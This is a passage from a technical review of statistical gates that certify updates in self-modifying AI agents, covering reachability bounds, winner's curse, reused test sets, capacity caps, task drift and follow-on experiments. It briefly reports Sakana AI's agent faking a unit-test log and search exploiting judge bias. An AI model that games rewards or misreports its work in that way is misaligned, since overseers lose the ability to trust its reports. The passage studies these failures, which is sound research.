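Cai and colleagues set their demand on L, the part of the gain that comes from failed tasks, and this has a tighter limit. On task t, a candidate can add at most 1 − V(t) to the incumbent's average reward V(t), and L weights this by the chance of failure ψ(t), so

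L ≤ E[ψ(t)(1 − V(t))] = Z ā ≤ 1 − J.

Z is the failure rate, and ā is how far the incumbent's average reward falls short of 1 on failed tasks.

Two agents with the same score can have very different limits on L. Suppose one always solves 80 of 100 equally likely tasks and always fails the other 20. Its L can be as high as 20 points. Another always solves 50 tasks and solves each of the other 50 on 60% of its runs, so it also scores 80%, but its L can't exceed 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 points. A perfect modification would raise either score by 20 points, yet only the first agent can meet a requirement that L be 10 points.

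The allowed change on retained tasks, δ, lowers the limit further, because guaranteeing a gain of γ requires λ = γ + (1 − Z)δ. If the agent is deterministic and its tasks are pass/fail, Z equals 1 − J, and a modification can qualify only if

J ≤ (1 − γ)/(1 + δ).

With γ at 2 points and δ at 5, no modification qualifies above a score of 93.3%, although up to 6.7 points of improvement remain. Reducing δ to 1 point raises the cutoff to 97.0%.

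### Equal scores, different chances

Below the limit, a construction in the first version of Cai and colleagues' paper shows that complete knowledge of how an agent handles user tasks isn't enough to determine its reachability. The agent faces two equally likely tasks, and it always fails one and always solves the other. It can write only two modifications, one of which changes nothing. The other repairs the failed task without affecting the solved one, so L is 50 points and D, the average change on retained tasks, is zero. If the developer demands an L of 25 points and no change on retained tasks, only the repair qualifies.

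Two copies of this agent could differ only in the part of the prompt that the agent uses when it modifies itself. That part has no effect on user tasks, so both copies have the same score, failure rate and set of qualified modifications. But it can affect which modification the agent writes, so one copy might write the repair on 90% of its runs and the other on 1%.

The same idea applies when the scores differ. Suppose one agent fails one of ten tasks, another fails five, and repairing any one failure counts as a good modification. If the first agent's self-modification prompt leads it directly to the repair, while the second's rarely leads to a valid edit, the agent with the better score also has the higher reachability. Swapping the prompts could give the other agent the higher reachability.

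The construction rules out a general law linking score to reachability, but the two could still tend to be related in real systems. The probabilities in the construction can be chosen freely, whereas in a real agent the same coding skill may help with both user tasks and self-modification.

### What it would take to get a formula

An appendix to the revised paper derives a formula for reachability, but only with an extra assumption. Fix the agent, its history and the limit δ, and let s be the highest L that the generation process can approach while respecting that limit. If the probability of getting close to s falls off roughly like a power of the remaining distance, then as the demand λ approaches s,

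reachability ≈ (s − λ)^θ,

apart from a factor that varies more slowly than any power. The exponent θ describes how rare the best modifications are. When the distance to s halves, reachability roughly halves if θ is 1 and falls to about an eighth if θ is 3.

This formula describes a rising demand on a fixed agent. It would apply to a rising score only if s always equaled 1 − J and nothing else about the generation process changed. Under those assumptions, with θ = 2 and a demand of 5 points, the distance s − λ would shrink from 25 points at a score of 70% to 5 points at 90%, and reachability would fall 25-fold.

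Neither assumption has much support. Cai and colleagues point out that s can be well below the theoretical limit if the agent never writes modifications near the best possible ones. An agent that only repairs output formats might have an s of 8 points at both scores, and then the formula would not predict a fall in reachability. Changing the harness can also change how the agent writes later modifications.

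### Are better solvers better improvers?

Sakana AI expects agents with higher scores to be better at generating good modifications. Self-modification is a coding task for its agent, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) treats higher coding scores as evidence that the agent is better able to improve itself further.

Some of its results fit this view. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published comparisons. The search reached 50% on SWE-bench and 38% on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, when improved agents wrote the later modifications, compared with 39% and 28% when the original agent wrote all of them. The improved agents seem to have been better at writing modifications, although luck in the search may explain part of the gap.

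But a better score is an unreliable sign of a better improver. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a search that measures an agent by the combined benchmark results of all its descendants. The scores that earlier systems used to choose agents for further modification correlated with this measure at only 0.27 to 0.44. An estimate based on the descendants tested so far correlated with it at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

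The low correlations are positive, so they don't suggest that better agents produce worse descendants. They also don't show that better agents are more likely to write useful modifications, because a descendant inherits most of its parent's code, and a strong agent can have strong descendants even if none of them improves on it. Measurement noise and a narrow range of scores would both weaken the correlation. The descendant-based estimate also has an advantage because it uses the same kind of evidence as the quantity it predicts.

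A more direct test is to give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls this a same-start comparison and describes a few examples. In STOP, a program that improves other programs also rewrote itself. The rewritten version was a better improver when it used GPT-4, but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In AIDE², an agent found by automatic search and one designed by people improved the same system, with three runs each. Their final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference.

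These comparisons hold the remaining room for improvement constant, which an ordinary run of self-modification can't do. As a run continues, the system and its remaining failures change, and the way it writes modifications may change too. Any of these changes could explain why Cai and colleagues found fewer qualified proposals after updates.

### Stronger models don't always write better updates

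In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the model that writes the updates from the agent that uses them. Seven models, given the same instructions and budget, took turns updating the harnesses of three agents, which were based on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.

The average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the ranking changed between benchmarks. Updates by Qwen3-235B produced the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified (8.2 points) but the smallest on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use (0.6 points). On SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can apply written procedures, updates by the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain (3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6). On one task that Lin and colleagues examined closely, these two models wrote procedures with the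 same steps.

"Flat" is a fair description of the ranking, but the benchmarks may be too small to detect moderate differences. SkillsBench pass rates change in steps of about 1.2 points, which implies fewer than 90 tasks, so the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 is little more than one task per agent. A spread of 3.1 points is also large compared with gains of a few points. The experiment also measured average gains rather than how often a model writes a qualified modification.

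The agent that uses the updates mattered more. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified. Each gain is the highest of three, one per writer, so all the gains are probably somewhat too high.

| Agent's model | Starting score | Gain (points) | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 21% |
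| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 10% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling effect. Opus 4.6 was still almost 26 points below the maximum score and Haiku 4.5 was 34 points below, so the maximum score can't be that ceiling. The remaining tasks may need abilities that the models lack and a better harness can't supply.

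The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, had the most room to improve but gained little. On SkillsBench, it loaded a written procedure in only 25% of its attempts and followed the procedure in 14% of those. An edit that helps one agent can therefore be useless to another, and good modifications can be rare even when the score is low.

The differences between improvers were much larger in other experiments. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), where models build agents on their own, only five of 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built baseline, and four of those five used Claude Sonnet or Opus.

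*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 24 hours to improve an agent based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The models could rewrite the agent's harness, train its weights or do both. GPT-6 Astra raised the agent's average score over five benchmarks from 1.1% to 31.2%, while Kimi K3 raised it to only 7.9%.

The difference in task size probably explains much of the contrast. Lin and colleagues' writers added skills, prompts and memories to agents that mostly worked already. Xiao and colleagues' models had to decide what to change in a nearly useless system, whether to train it, and when to abandon an approach. These models were also newer, so the two experiments didn't test the same range of ability.

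### Why the largest gain often comes first

In *CoEvoBench*, the first candidate typically delivered about three quarters of a run's total gain. The first rise in score was the largest in 25 of the 28 improving runs in which an audit found no cheating. In runs with at least five candidates, new best scores were less than half as common in the second half of the work after the first candidate as in the first half.

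The hard limit doesn't explain this. On a set of command-line tasks called TB-Lite, GPT-6 Astra's final systems averaged 24.4%, more than 75 points below the maximum. A reference system built on the instruction-tuned version of the same small model scored 46.5%, which shows that much better systems were possible.

The starting point explains part of the early jump. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the base model couldn't follow the required format for its actions, so a better interface could let it use abilities it already had. The first candidate can also contain many changes, because it includes everything a researcher model did before its first evaluation on the selection set, whose tasks the model couldn't see.

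The decline in new bests is partly due to chance. If a run has 11 equally good candidates with random differences in score, the k-th has a 1/k chance of being the best so far. On average, candidates 2 to 6 set 1.45 new bests and candidates 7 to 11 set 0.57, a fall of 61% even though the generator hasn't become any worse.

Xiao and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the order of the candidates within each run. Candidates in the first half set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, but those in the second half did not. Early feedback therefore seems to have produced real progress. The second-half result shows that progress slowed, but not that the models had become less likely to write a good modification than at the start.

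Noise in the scores makes late progress harder to see. The selection set for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, has only 51 tasks, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest of several measured scores usually includes some luck, so a later candidate can be better than the current best and still fail to beat its recorded score. Testing both on new tasks would remove this disadvantage.

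Some of the slowdown did come from how the models worked. On TB-Lite, Qwen3.8-max trained a version that was no better than the base model, attributed this to a lack of data and trained again. GPT-6 Astra abandoned training after one comparison in which training lowered the score. The two runs ended with almost the same test score, but Qwen3.8-max had spent much more of its time on an approach that wasn't working.

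Earlier improvements can also be hard to combine with later ones. In one of Astra's AppWorld runs, trained weights solved five more selection tasks than the base model. After Astra revised the harness, the same weights solved four fewer than the base model, because they had learned to work with the old harness. After retraining on data from the new harness, they again solved more tasks than the base model, this time by four.

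Astra's longest run, also on AppWorld, had 16 candidates. After the early gains, only two candidates set new bests, and both combined a harness revision with retraining. A generator that changes only one component at a time could easily miss such improvements, because either change may look useless or harmful on its own.

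## Do more candidates help when evaluation data are fixed?

If a single attempt rarely yields a good modification, a system can make many attempts and keep the best result. Each extra attempt adds a chance of finding a good modification, but when test data are fixed, it also makes good modifications harder to tell from ones that scored well by luck. Unlimited testing would remove this drawback.

### The case for a larger pool

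Suppose each run of the generation process yields a qualified modification with probability P, independently of the other runs. All N runs fail with probability (1 − P)^N, so the pool contains at least one qualified modification with probability

1 − (1 − P)^N.

With P = 5%, this probability is 5% for one candidate, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Cai and colleagues prove that no method of testing and choosing candidates can succeed more often than this, because it can't choose a modification that isn't in the pool.

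The candidates in one round usually share a context, such as the same failure reports and history, so a misleading context can make all of them worse. Suppose half of all contexts give P = 10% and the other half give P = 0. The average P is 5%, but fifty candidates from one context include a qualified modification only about 50% of the time, rather than the 92% that the formula gives for P = 5%. With a shared context, the chance of success is never higher than the formula gives at the average P. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − P)^N flattens as P rises, so an above-average P raises the chance less than an equally below-average P lowers it. If each run drew its own context independently, for example by looking at a different random set of failures, the formula would hold at the average P.

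A system can also combine edits from the pool, since two edits may qualify together when neither does alone. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, but testing the pairs too raises the number of comparisons from 10 to 55.

### What it costs to certify a pool

For a pool, Cai and colleagues' certifier needs joint confidence, which means that all the intervals for L (the gain from failed tasks) and D (the average change on retained tasks) contain their true values at once with probability at least 1 − β. If R is again the probability that the system adopts a modification that is both qualified and certified, then

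(1 − β)[1 − (1 − P⁺)^N] ≤ R ≤ 1 − (1 − P)^N.

As before, P⁺ is the probability of generating a modification that clears each requirement by the full width of the interval, and so is sure to pass when the intervals are correct. If the intervals are correct and the pool contains such a modification, a selector that always picks a certified candidate when there is one must succeed, which gives the lower bound.

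In this lower bound, a larger N gives the system more chances to generate a modification that is sure to pass, but it also widens the intervals, so fewer modifications are sure to pass.

To see the size of the second effect, consider L alone, with 400 tasks per candidate, 95% joint confidence and a required L of 5 points. Each task contributes a number between −1 and 1, so dividing the 5% error among N candidates in Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of

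√(2 ln(2N/0.05)/400).

With one candidate, the radius is 13.6 points and the interval is 27.2 points wide, so the guarantee covers modifications with a true L of at least 32.2 points. With ten candidates, the radius is 17.3 points and that minimum rises to 39.6 points. A modification with a true L of 33 points is therefore covered if it is the only candidate, but not if it is one of ten.

The guarantee is weaker, but the actual success rate need not fall. The modification needs a measured L of 22.3 points to pass in the pool of ten, and the measurement will usually be close to 33. The guarantee must also cover the unlikely case where the measurement is a full radius below the true value.

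Success rates do fall if too many candidates share a fixed number of test runs. Suppose a deterministic agent fails 30% of its tasks. One in twenty of its edits repairs most of these failures, for an L of 25 points, and the rest repair nothing. The developer can afford 4,000 paired comparisons and gives each candidate an equal number of its own tasks. Considering L alone, the same formula gives these results:

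| Candidates | Tasks each | Pool contains a good edit | L covered by the guarantee (points) | Gate certifies a good edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 5% | 13.6 | 5% |
| 5 | 800 | 23% | 28.0 | 23% |
| 10 | 400 | 40% | 39.6 | 37% |
| 20 | 200 | 64% | 56.7 | 3% |
| 40 | 100 | 87% | 81.8 | below 0.1% |

With ten candidates, the guarantee covers no possible edit, because L can't exceed the 30-point failure rate. The system still succeeds 37% of the time, which is about the best it can do with this test and budget. With forty candidates, the pool very probably contains a good edit, but the gate almost never has enough data to certify it. A sharper test would make a larger pool worthwhile, but if the pool kept growing, the gate would eventually have too little data again.

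The tradeoff is milder for a developer who is short of graded tasks but not computing power. All the candidates can run on the same tasks, because the joint guarantee doesn't require their errors to be independent. Keeping the radius at 13.6 points takes 400 tasks for one candidate, about 650 for ten and about 1,150 for a thousand. But the thousand candidates would need more than a million runs in total.

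### The luckiest of many useless candidates

The formula that makes a large pool attractive applies to bad candidates too, which is why the certifier divides the error among them.

Many systems simply keep the candidate with the highest score. That score tends to overstate the candidate's quality, because being lucky helped it win. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates how large the effect can be in a loop where nothing ever improves. The loop tests N useless proposals on a fixed set of tasks and accepts one whenever it beats the incumbent's recorded score. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the expected number of acceptances is

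1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

If every proposal is only as good as the starting system, and the system accepts each one that beats the highest score so far, it will accept an average of 2.9 of 25 proposals, 4.2 of 99 and 6.5 of 1,000. This assumes that the errors in the scores are independent and have the same distribution. If the errors are also normally distributed, testing 99 proposals raises the recorded score by an average of 2.51 standard errors. On a test with a standard error of 5 points, the system would appear to gain about 12.5 points without improving at all. The average apparent gain is the same whether the 99 proposals are tested one per round or all in one round.

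Real loops should usually show a smaller effect, because candidates that share tasks and most of their code also share much of the random error in their scores. If these errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. The calculation is most useful as a benchmark for how much apparent progress selection alone could produce.

An audit on new tasks removes this illusion on average, but many studies don't run one. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement and found that 60% reported results on tasks they had not used for any selection. In a random sample that a human coder also checked, the figure was 45%.

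Testing on new tasks doesn't correct systematic mistakes that the auditor shares with the judge that guided the search. Suppose a language-model judge favours long answers, and selection has raised the system's score by 6 points only by exploiting this bias. If the auditor has half the bias, the audit will overstate the true gain by 3 points, however many tasks it uses. In one self-play study, a judge learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted. A larger pool of candidates could make the problem worse by giving the search more chances to find answers that exploit the shared bias. Running code against unit tests avoids the problem only for the properties that the tests check.

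### Reusing the same tests

The winner's curse can arise even when all the candidates exist before testing starts. Reusing the tests in later rounds adds another problem, because the system writes new candidates in response to earlier results. Dividing the allowed error probability by the number of candidates is no longer enough, since the candidates now depend on the test data.

TRUST assumes a limit on the resulting bias and corrects for it. REUSE, the gate by Sun and colleagues, instead limits what the proposer can learn. After each round, the proposer sees which candidate the gate accepted, if any, but no scores or individual results. It can get more detailed feedback from separate development data.

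This restriction makes the possible sequences of decisions countable. Once the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, the first decision has K + 1 possible outcomes, where K is the number of candidates per round, and each outcome leads to a definite set of candidates for the second round. Each possible sequence of decisions therefore determines its candidates without further use of the test data. An ordinary test is valid for each of these candidates, so dividing the error budget among all possible sequences controls the error for whichever one occurs.

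If the gate has accepted p candidates before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds with acceptances. REUSE gives each comparison an error level of

α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) C(t − 1, p) K^(p+1)].

With α = 5%, the significance level in round 10 after two acceptances is about two in a billion with eight candidates per round and about one in a million with one. The stricter level raises the smallest gain the test can reliably detect only modestly, because that gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/level. By Sun and colleagues' formula, with 2,000 tasks and versions that disagree on 10% of them, that gain is about 4.5 points with eight candidates and 3.8 with one.

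In the forest-cover experiment described earlier, taking the best of each round's candidates worked well despite accepting some false improvements. In 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, this method accepted an average of 13 changes per run, compared with 3.2 for REUSE, and 75 of its acceptances in total were false. Its final true gain was 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. After up to 1,600 candidates, the reused test set overstated the method's gain by only 0.43 points.

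A simpler rule that divided the 5% error equally among all 1,600 comparisons gained only 2.35 points. REUSE is more lenient than this rule in the early rounds, when large gains tend to be most common, but stricter for most of the run, so its error levels seem unlikely to explain the whole difference in gains.

The small overstatement is consistent with earlier studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, which *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites as finding less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. But Gao and colleagues' greedy gate overfitted badly when it reused 20 tasks, so a small test set calls for more caution than a large one. The guarantee for REUSE also requires test data independent of everything that shaped the search, which rules out a public benchmark that the language model saw during training.

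### Limiting what the system can become

Counting the alternatives becomes much harder if the system can keep expanding its range of possible behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a program that labels points on a line using the sign of a polynomial. The program raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results on the training data. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, even a random one. Once d + 1 reaches the number of training points, a perfect fit is no evidence that the program will label new points correctly.

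A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Here it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues study a guarantee that, with enough data, the learner gets close to the best predictor in its family, whatever distribution the data come from. They prove that self-modification preserves this guarantee if and only if the union of all the families the learner can reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because a family containing one polynomial has VC dimension zero, while the family of all polynomials has infinite VC dimension.

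In their setting, the learner makes a change only if it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately. Requiring a proof doesn't remove the problem, because the learner calculates utility from limited evidence. A proof can be correct about the score on the current data without establishing anything about new data.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change if it improves performance on an independent validation sample by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. They call this a Two-Gate rule, but "capacity-cap rule" is clearer because it is unrelated to Cai and colleagues' test. In the polynomial example, raising the degree adds capacity, but switching to another training algorithm does not.

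One way to cap capacity for an agent that edits its harness is to limit the length of its edits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible edits of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the gain from all of them to within 13.6 points, with 95% joint confidence, takes about 76,000 tasks, compared with 400 for a single edit chosen in advance.

The larger figure allows for a search that could find the most overrated of all these edits, which no real generator could do. Similarly, a learner that exceeds the capacity cap may still do well on the tasks it faces. It loses a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, which is much stronger than most developers need.

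### Screening many candidates and confirming one

A simpler way to use a large pool is to screen all the candidates on one sample, pick the most promising, and test only that one on fresh data. Because the developer chooses before anyone looks at the fresh data, the test has to account for only one candidate. The developer can then set N = 1 in Cai and colleagues' intervals, and Sun and colleagues allow K = 1 if development data determine the choice. The Statistical Gödel Machine also separates screening from confirmation.

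In the example with 4,000 comparisons, the developer could screen forty candidates on 50 tasks each and use the remaining 2,000 tasks for confirmation. A good edit would repair about 12 of its 50 screening tasks, while the useless ones would repair none, so the good edit would almost certainly be selected for confirmation. It would then need a measured L of only 11.1 points to pass. The system would succeed about 87% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when the developer tries to certify all forty candidates at once.

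This example makes screening look easier than it usually is, because the useless edits never score well by chance. Suppose one candidate has a true gain of 5 points and the other 39 have none. If the two versions disagree on a quarter of the tasks, each gain measured on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. With independent errors, the good candidate comes first only about 10% of the time. If a useless candidate comes first, confirmation will probably reject it, but the good candidate will already have been dropped in screening.

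The developer can reduce this risk by confirming several finalists. Testing three on the same fresh tasks, with joint confidence, takes about 30% more tasks than testing one, and also more runs.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses screening and fresh confirmation to train groups of four agents based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B. In each round, the current group works on new training tasks, and an automatic check decides which of its outputs are good enough to train on. The researchers train several candidate groups on these outputs and rank them on a selection set. They then take the highest-ranked candidate that passes checks on token use, answer format and control tasks, and compare it with the current group on confirmation tasks that no earlier round has used. The candidate replaces the current group only if its lead is large enough.

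On PlanBench, where the groups planned how to rearrange blocks, all four rounds produced a new generation. The gains on 800 fresh problems per round were 29.5, 8.0, 2.4 and 2.1 points. On HiddenBench, where each agent knows only some of the facts needed for a decision, one run had five successful rounds and three in which the candidate failed. The failed rounds also used up confirmation data.

Fresh data also keep a better successor from being rejected because the score it must beat was inflated by luck. This is one reason He and colleagues give for not reusing a confirmation set. The PlanBench results fit this explanation. The third generation gained 2.4 points on fresh problems but only 0.3 on the reused selection set. However, that set has only 300 problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

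The card game Hanabi allows a more direct check for a winner's curse, because most generations played two sets of 600 fresh deals, first as the candidate and then as the group to beat. The first five trained generations scored on average less than 0.02 points lower the second time, on a 25-point scale, so there was no sign of one. But the fifth generation beat the fourth by only 0.087 points, with a standard error of 0.074, which is weak evidence of improvement.

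The PlanBench rule required a lead of at least 1.645 standard errors, which limits the risk of a false acceptance to about 5% per round, but the risk over the whole run can be higher. The design also needs a steady supply of new tasks. A program can generate block problems and card deals indefinitely, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, fewer than the number used for confirmation in one PlanBench round.

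## Does a certified gain lead to lasting progress?

If the tasks and the reward stay the same, certified gains last and add up from one update to the next. They don't guarantee that the system will keep finding improvements.

### How certified gains add up

In Two-Gate, the test by Cai and colleagues, each attempt k comes with a guaranteed gain Δ_k. The chance that the test accepts a candidate with a smaller true gain is at most β_k. Both versions of the paper prove that after K attempts

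J(A_K) − J(A_0) ≥ the sum of Δ_k over the accepted attempts,

with probability at least 1 − (β_0 + β_1 + … + β_(K−1)).

The proof uses the union bound. The chance that any attempt accepts a candidate with less than its guaranteed gain is at most the sum of the β_k. If this never happens, each accepted update raises the score by at least Δ_k and every other attempt leaves the agent unchanged, so the total gain from the first agent to the last is at least the sum of the Δ_k over the accepted updates. As with SGM's error budget, the attempts don't have to be independent.

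Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts with β_k = 0.25% each, and four of them succeed with guaranteed gains of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 points. The final agent is then at least 7.5 points better than the original, unless a guarantee fails, which happens in at most 5% of runs. Because every guaranteed gain is above zero, small tolerated losses can't add up to a decline, as they can under TRUST. SGM, by contrast, guarantees only that the score won't fall.

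The theorem covers the average score, but the set of tasks the agent can solve may change substantially over several updates. The limit on retained tasks compares each candidate with the current version, not the original. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and each of three updates repairs 8 tasks and breaks 3. The score rises to 85%, and no update breaks more than 5% of the tasks solved at the time. But if all the broken tasks come from the original 70 and stay broken, the agent has lost 9 of them, or 13%.

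Cai and colleagues also bound the total change since the start, but estimation errors loosen this bound with every accepted update. In a design from the first version, with a failure rate of 10%, these errors add about 22 points per update, so after five updates the bound exceeds 100 points and is uninformative.

### When the tasks or the reward are not what they seem

The tasks that users bring may change during a run. Cai and colleagues measure this drift by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of tasks. If the distance between one step and the next is η_k, no agent's expected reward can change by more than η_k, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound for the whole run becomes

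J_K(A_K) − J_0(A_0) ≥ (sum of Δ_k over the accepted attempts) − (η_0 + η_1 + … + η_(K−1)),

where J_k is the expected reward on the tasks of step k.

Drift accumulates at every step, including those where the agent adopts nothing. In the example with 20 attempts, a drift of half a point per step subtracts 10 points, more than the 7.5 points the agent gained. This is a worst case, in which the agent solved the tasks that disappear and fails the tasks that replace them. Still, if the gate seldom accepts a modification, drift has more time to cancel the certified gains.

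If the test tasks differ from the real tasks, testing can overstate the candidate's score and understate the incumbent's, so it can overstate the gain by twice the maximum error in either score. If each version's score on the test tasks can be off by up to 1 point, a certified gain of 3 points guarantees a gain of only 1 point in real use.

An update can also cause drift, for example if people give a better agent harder tasks. To guarantee a gain despite this drift, the developer needs a limit on the drift's size before adopting the update, because measurements made afterwards come too late to inform that decision.

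If a reward can differ from true utility by up to ε on any output, the true gain can be up to 2ε smaller than the certified gain. This 2ε applies only once to a whole run, because the total gain depends only on the first and last versions. With ε = 2 points, ten certified gains of 1 point each guarantee a total true gain of at least 6 points, although none of them alone guarantees any.

However, the limit ε must hold for every output of the first and last versions, including outputs that nobody anticipated. Sakana AI's agent faked a log of unit tests. If a later version can earn full reward for worthless work in this way, ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer ensures any progress.

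### A certified step into a dead end

The accumulated total doesn't show how many updates are still to come. Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that solves one of four equally likely tasks. It always writes the same modification, which fixes one failed task and breaks nothing. The evaluator can check all four tasks exactly, so it certifies the gain with certainty, and the score rises from 25% to 50%.

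The new version also writes the same modification every time, though a different one from before. In one variant of the example, this modification repairs another task and the score rises to 75%. In the other, neither this modification nor any later one changes the result on any task, so the score stays at 50% forever and reachability falls from 100% to zero.

The two variants have the same first agent, proposals, test results and successor, and they don't differ until the second modification. A developer therefore could not tell which variant is the real one, however much testing they did in the first step.

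The example rules out a general guarantee, but it isn't evidence that dead ends are common. It works because Cai and colleagues can choose the effect of each edit freely. In a real harness, an edit's effects are probably related to those of earlier edits, and proving such a relation could support a guarantee about later steps. Cai and colleagues leave the search for such a relation to future work.

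Before adopting a candidate, a developer can also test modifications that the candidate writes, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its descendants' performance. This requires more evaluation, and progress could still stall one generation after those tested.

### Did good proposals become rarer?

The first version of the paper includes a small experiment on this question, using DS-1000's Python problems. Four runs started from the same harness, and each had two opportunities to update. Each time, the agent wrote four modifications and could adopt one that appeared to gain at least 5 points on failed tasks, change scores on retained tasks by at most 50 points, and beat the incumbent's average score. These criteria relied on point estimates, not certificates. Five of the eight opportunities led to an update.

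In each of four runs, Cai and colleagues drew 16 new modifications at the start and another 16 after each opportunity, and measured them on separate tasks. Across the runs, 58 of 64 modifications (90.6%) met the target at the start, 40 (62.5%) after the first opportunity, and 28 (43.8%) after the second. The share fell by an average of 46.9 percentage points over a run (90% interval 6.3 to 89.1), though in one run it ended higher than it began.

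Cai and colleagues warn that the result describes only these four runs and doesn't show that updating caused the fall. There were no comparison runs without updates. The agent also kept receiving failure records from the original harness, and those records may have become less useful once an update had repaired some of the failures. An agent with fewer failures left also has less room for another gain of 5 points.

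The revised version omits this study, and its results from a related DS-1000 experiment give a reason to distrust shares of this kind. The first version reported that 81% to 89% of modifications in that experiment met the same target, depending on how the agent generated them, but it used only one run per task. When Cai and colleagues retested the same modifications with three new runs per task, only 26% to 39% met the target.

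When each task is run only once, some recoveries from bad luck look like repairs. In one group of 56 tasks, the incumbent had failed 39. When it reran those 39 tasks unmodified, it succeeded in 12 of 117 runs. An edit that does nothing would therefore seem to repair about four of the 56 tasks, a gain of 7 points, which exceeds the target.

The four-run study also relied on point estimates, so its starting share of 91% may be far too high. The same error could explain part of the fall, because an agent that fails fewer tasks has fewer chances of a lucky repair.

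### Measuring the next update

*Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that followed each update with a second one. It used five language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that train on their own corrected answers. A model attempted mathematics or programming problems and retried the ones it had failed, and an automatic check kept only correct solutions. In each run, the researchers trained three candidates from the same starting model, each on a different pair of these solutions. Each candidate then repeated the process in three separate continuations, writing its own new solutions each time. The 64 runs produced 192 candidates and 576 continuations.

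The researchers tested each model on three sets of questions: new problems like the training problems, different problems in the same field, and general-knowledge questions. They measured the model's change in accuracy from the starting model on each set and averaged the three changes. They used one group of questions to choose the best of the three candidates and a separate group to calculate the final scores. The table shows the average results for the chosen candidates.

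| Model | After the first update (points) | After a further update (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 |

The main analysis combined Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their average change was +0.02 points after the first update and −1.76 after the next. The difference of −1.78 points has a 95% interval from −2.88 to −0.68, and most of it comes from Llama-3.2-3B. The further decline was also clear for SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Qwen3-8B, whose interval runs from −1.91 to +0.63.

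Choosing the best candidate made the training method look less harmful after the first update than it was. Across all candidates of the two models in the main analysis, the average change after that update was −0.69 points. Selection therefore added about 0.70 points at first, but only 0.30 points of that advantage remained after the next update.

Llama-3.2-3B's further decline was mostly in the skills being trained. It lost 6.45 points on problems like the training problems and 3.88 on other problems in the same field, but almost nothing on general knowledge. A gate that checked only for forgotten knowledge would have missed the damage. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, since the scorer couldn't extract a number from 10.2% of the model's mathematics answers, up from 4.5%.

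These results show that a model's current score can be a poor predictor of its score after another update. They don't show that certified gains disappear, because there was hardly any gain to certify. The experiment also applied the next update to every candidate, whereas a gate would have tested that update and could have kept the earlier version.

Dutta and colleagues tried a simple gate on the first update. It required a gain on problems like the training problems and no loss on the other two sets. In the main analysis, the gate accepted about 22% of the chosen candidates, and the result was 0.27 points worse than never updating (interval −0.80 to +0.21). There is no evidence that this gate found real improvements, but it avoided most of the damage.

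The cause of the decline is also unclear. Fifty training steps on two solutions may be a bad way to train a model at any stage. In a smaller follow-up, the first update changed the score by −0.44 points and the further update by −1.20. Both intervals included zero, so the follow-up can't show that the further update does more harm because the model has already changed. It is also uncertain how far these results apply to harness edits, which don't change the model's weights.

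### Candidates that depend on the verdict

As mentioned earlier, *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no gate can judge every candidate correctly if a candidate's behaviour may depend on the verdict. The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. A perfect gate would always reach a decision, and it would accept a candidate exactly when the candidate scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose such a gate exists. Take an incumbent that outputs 0, and a candidate that follows these instructions:

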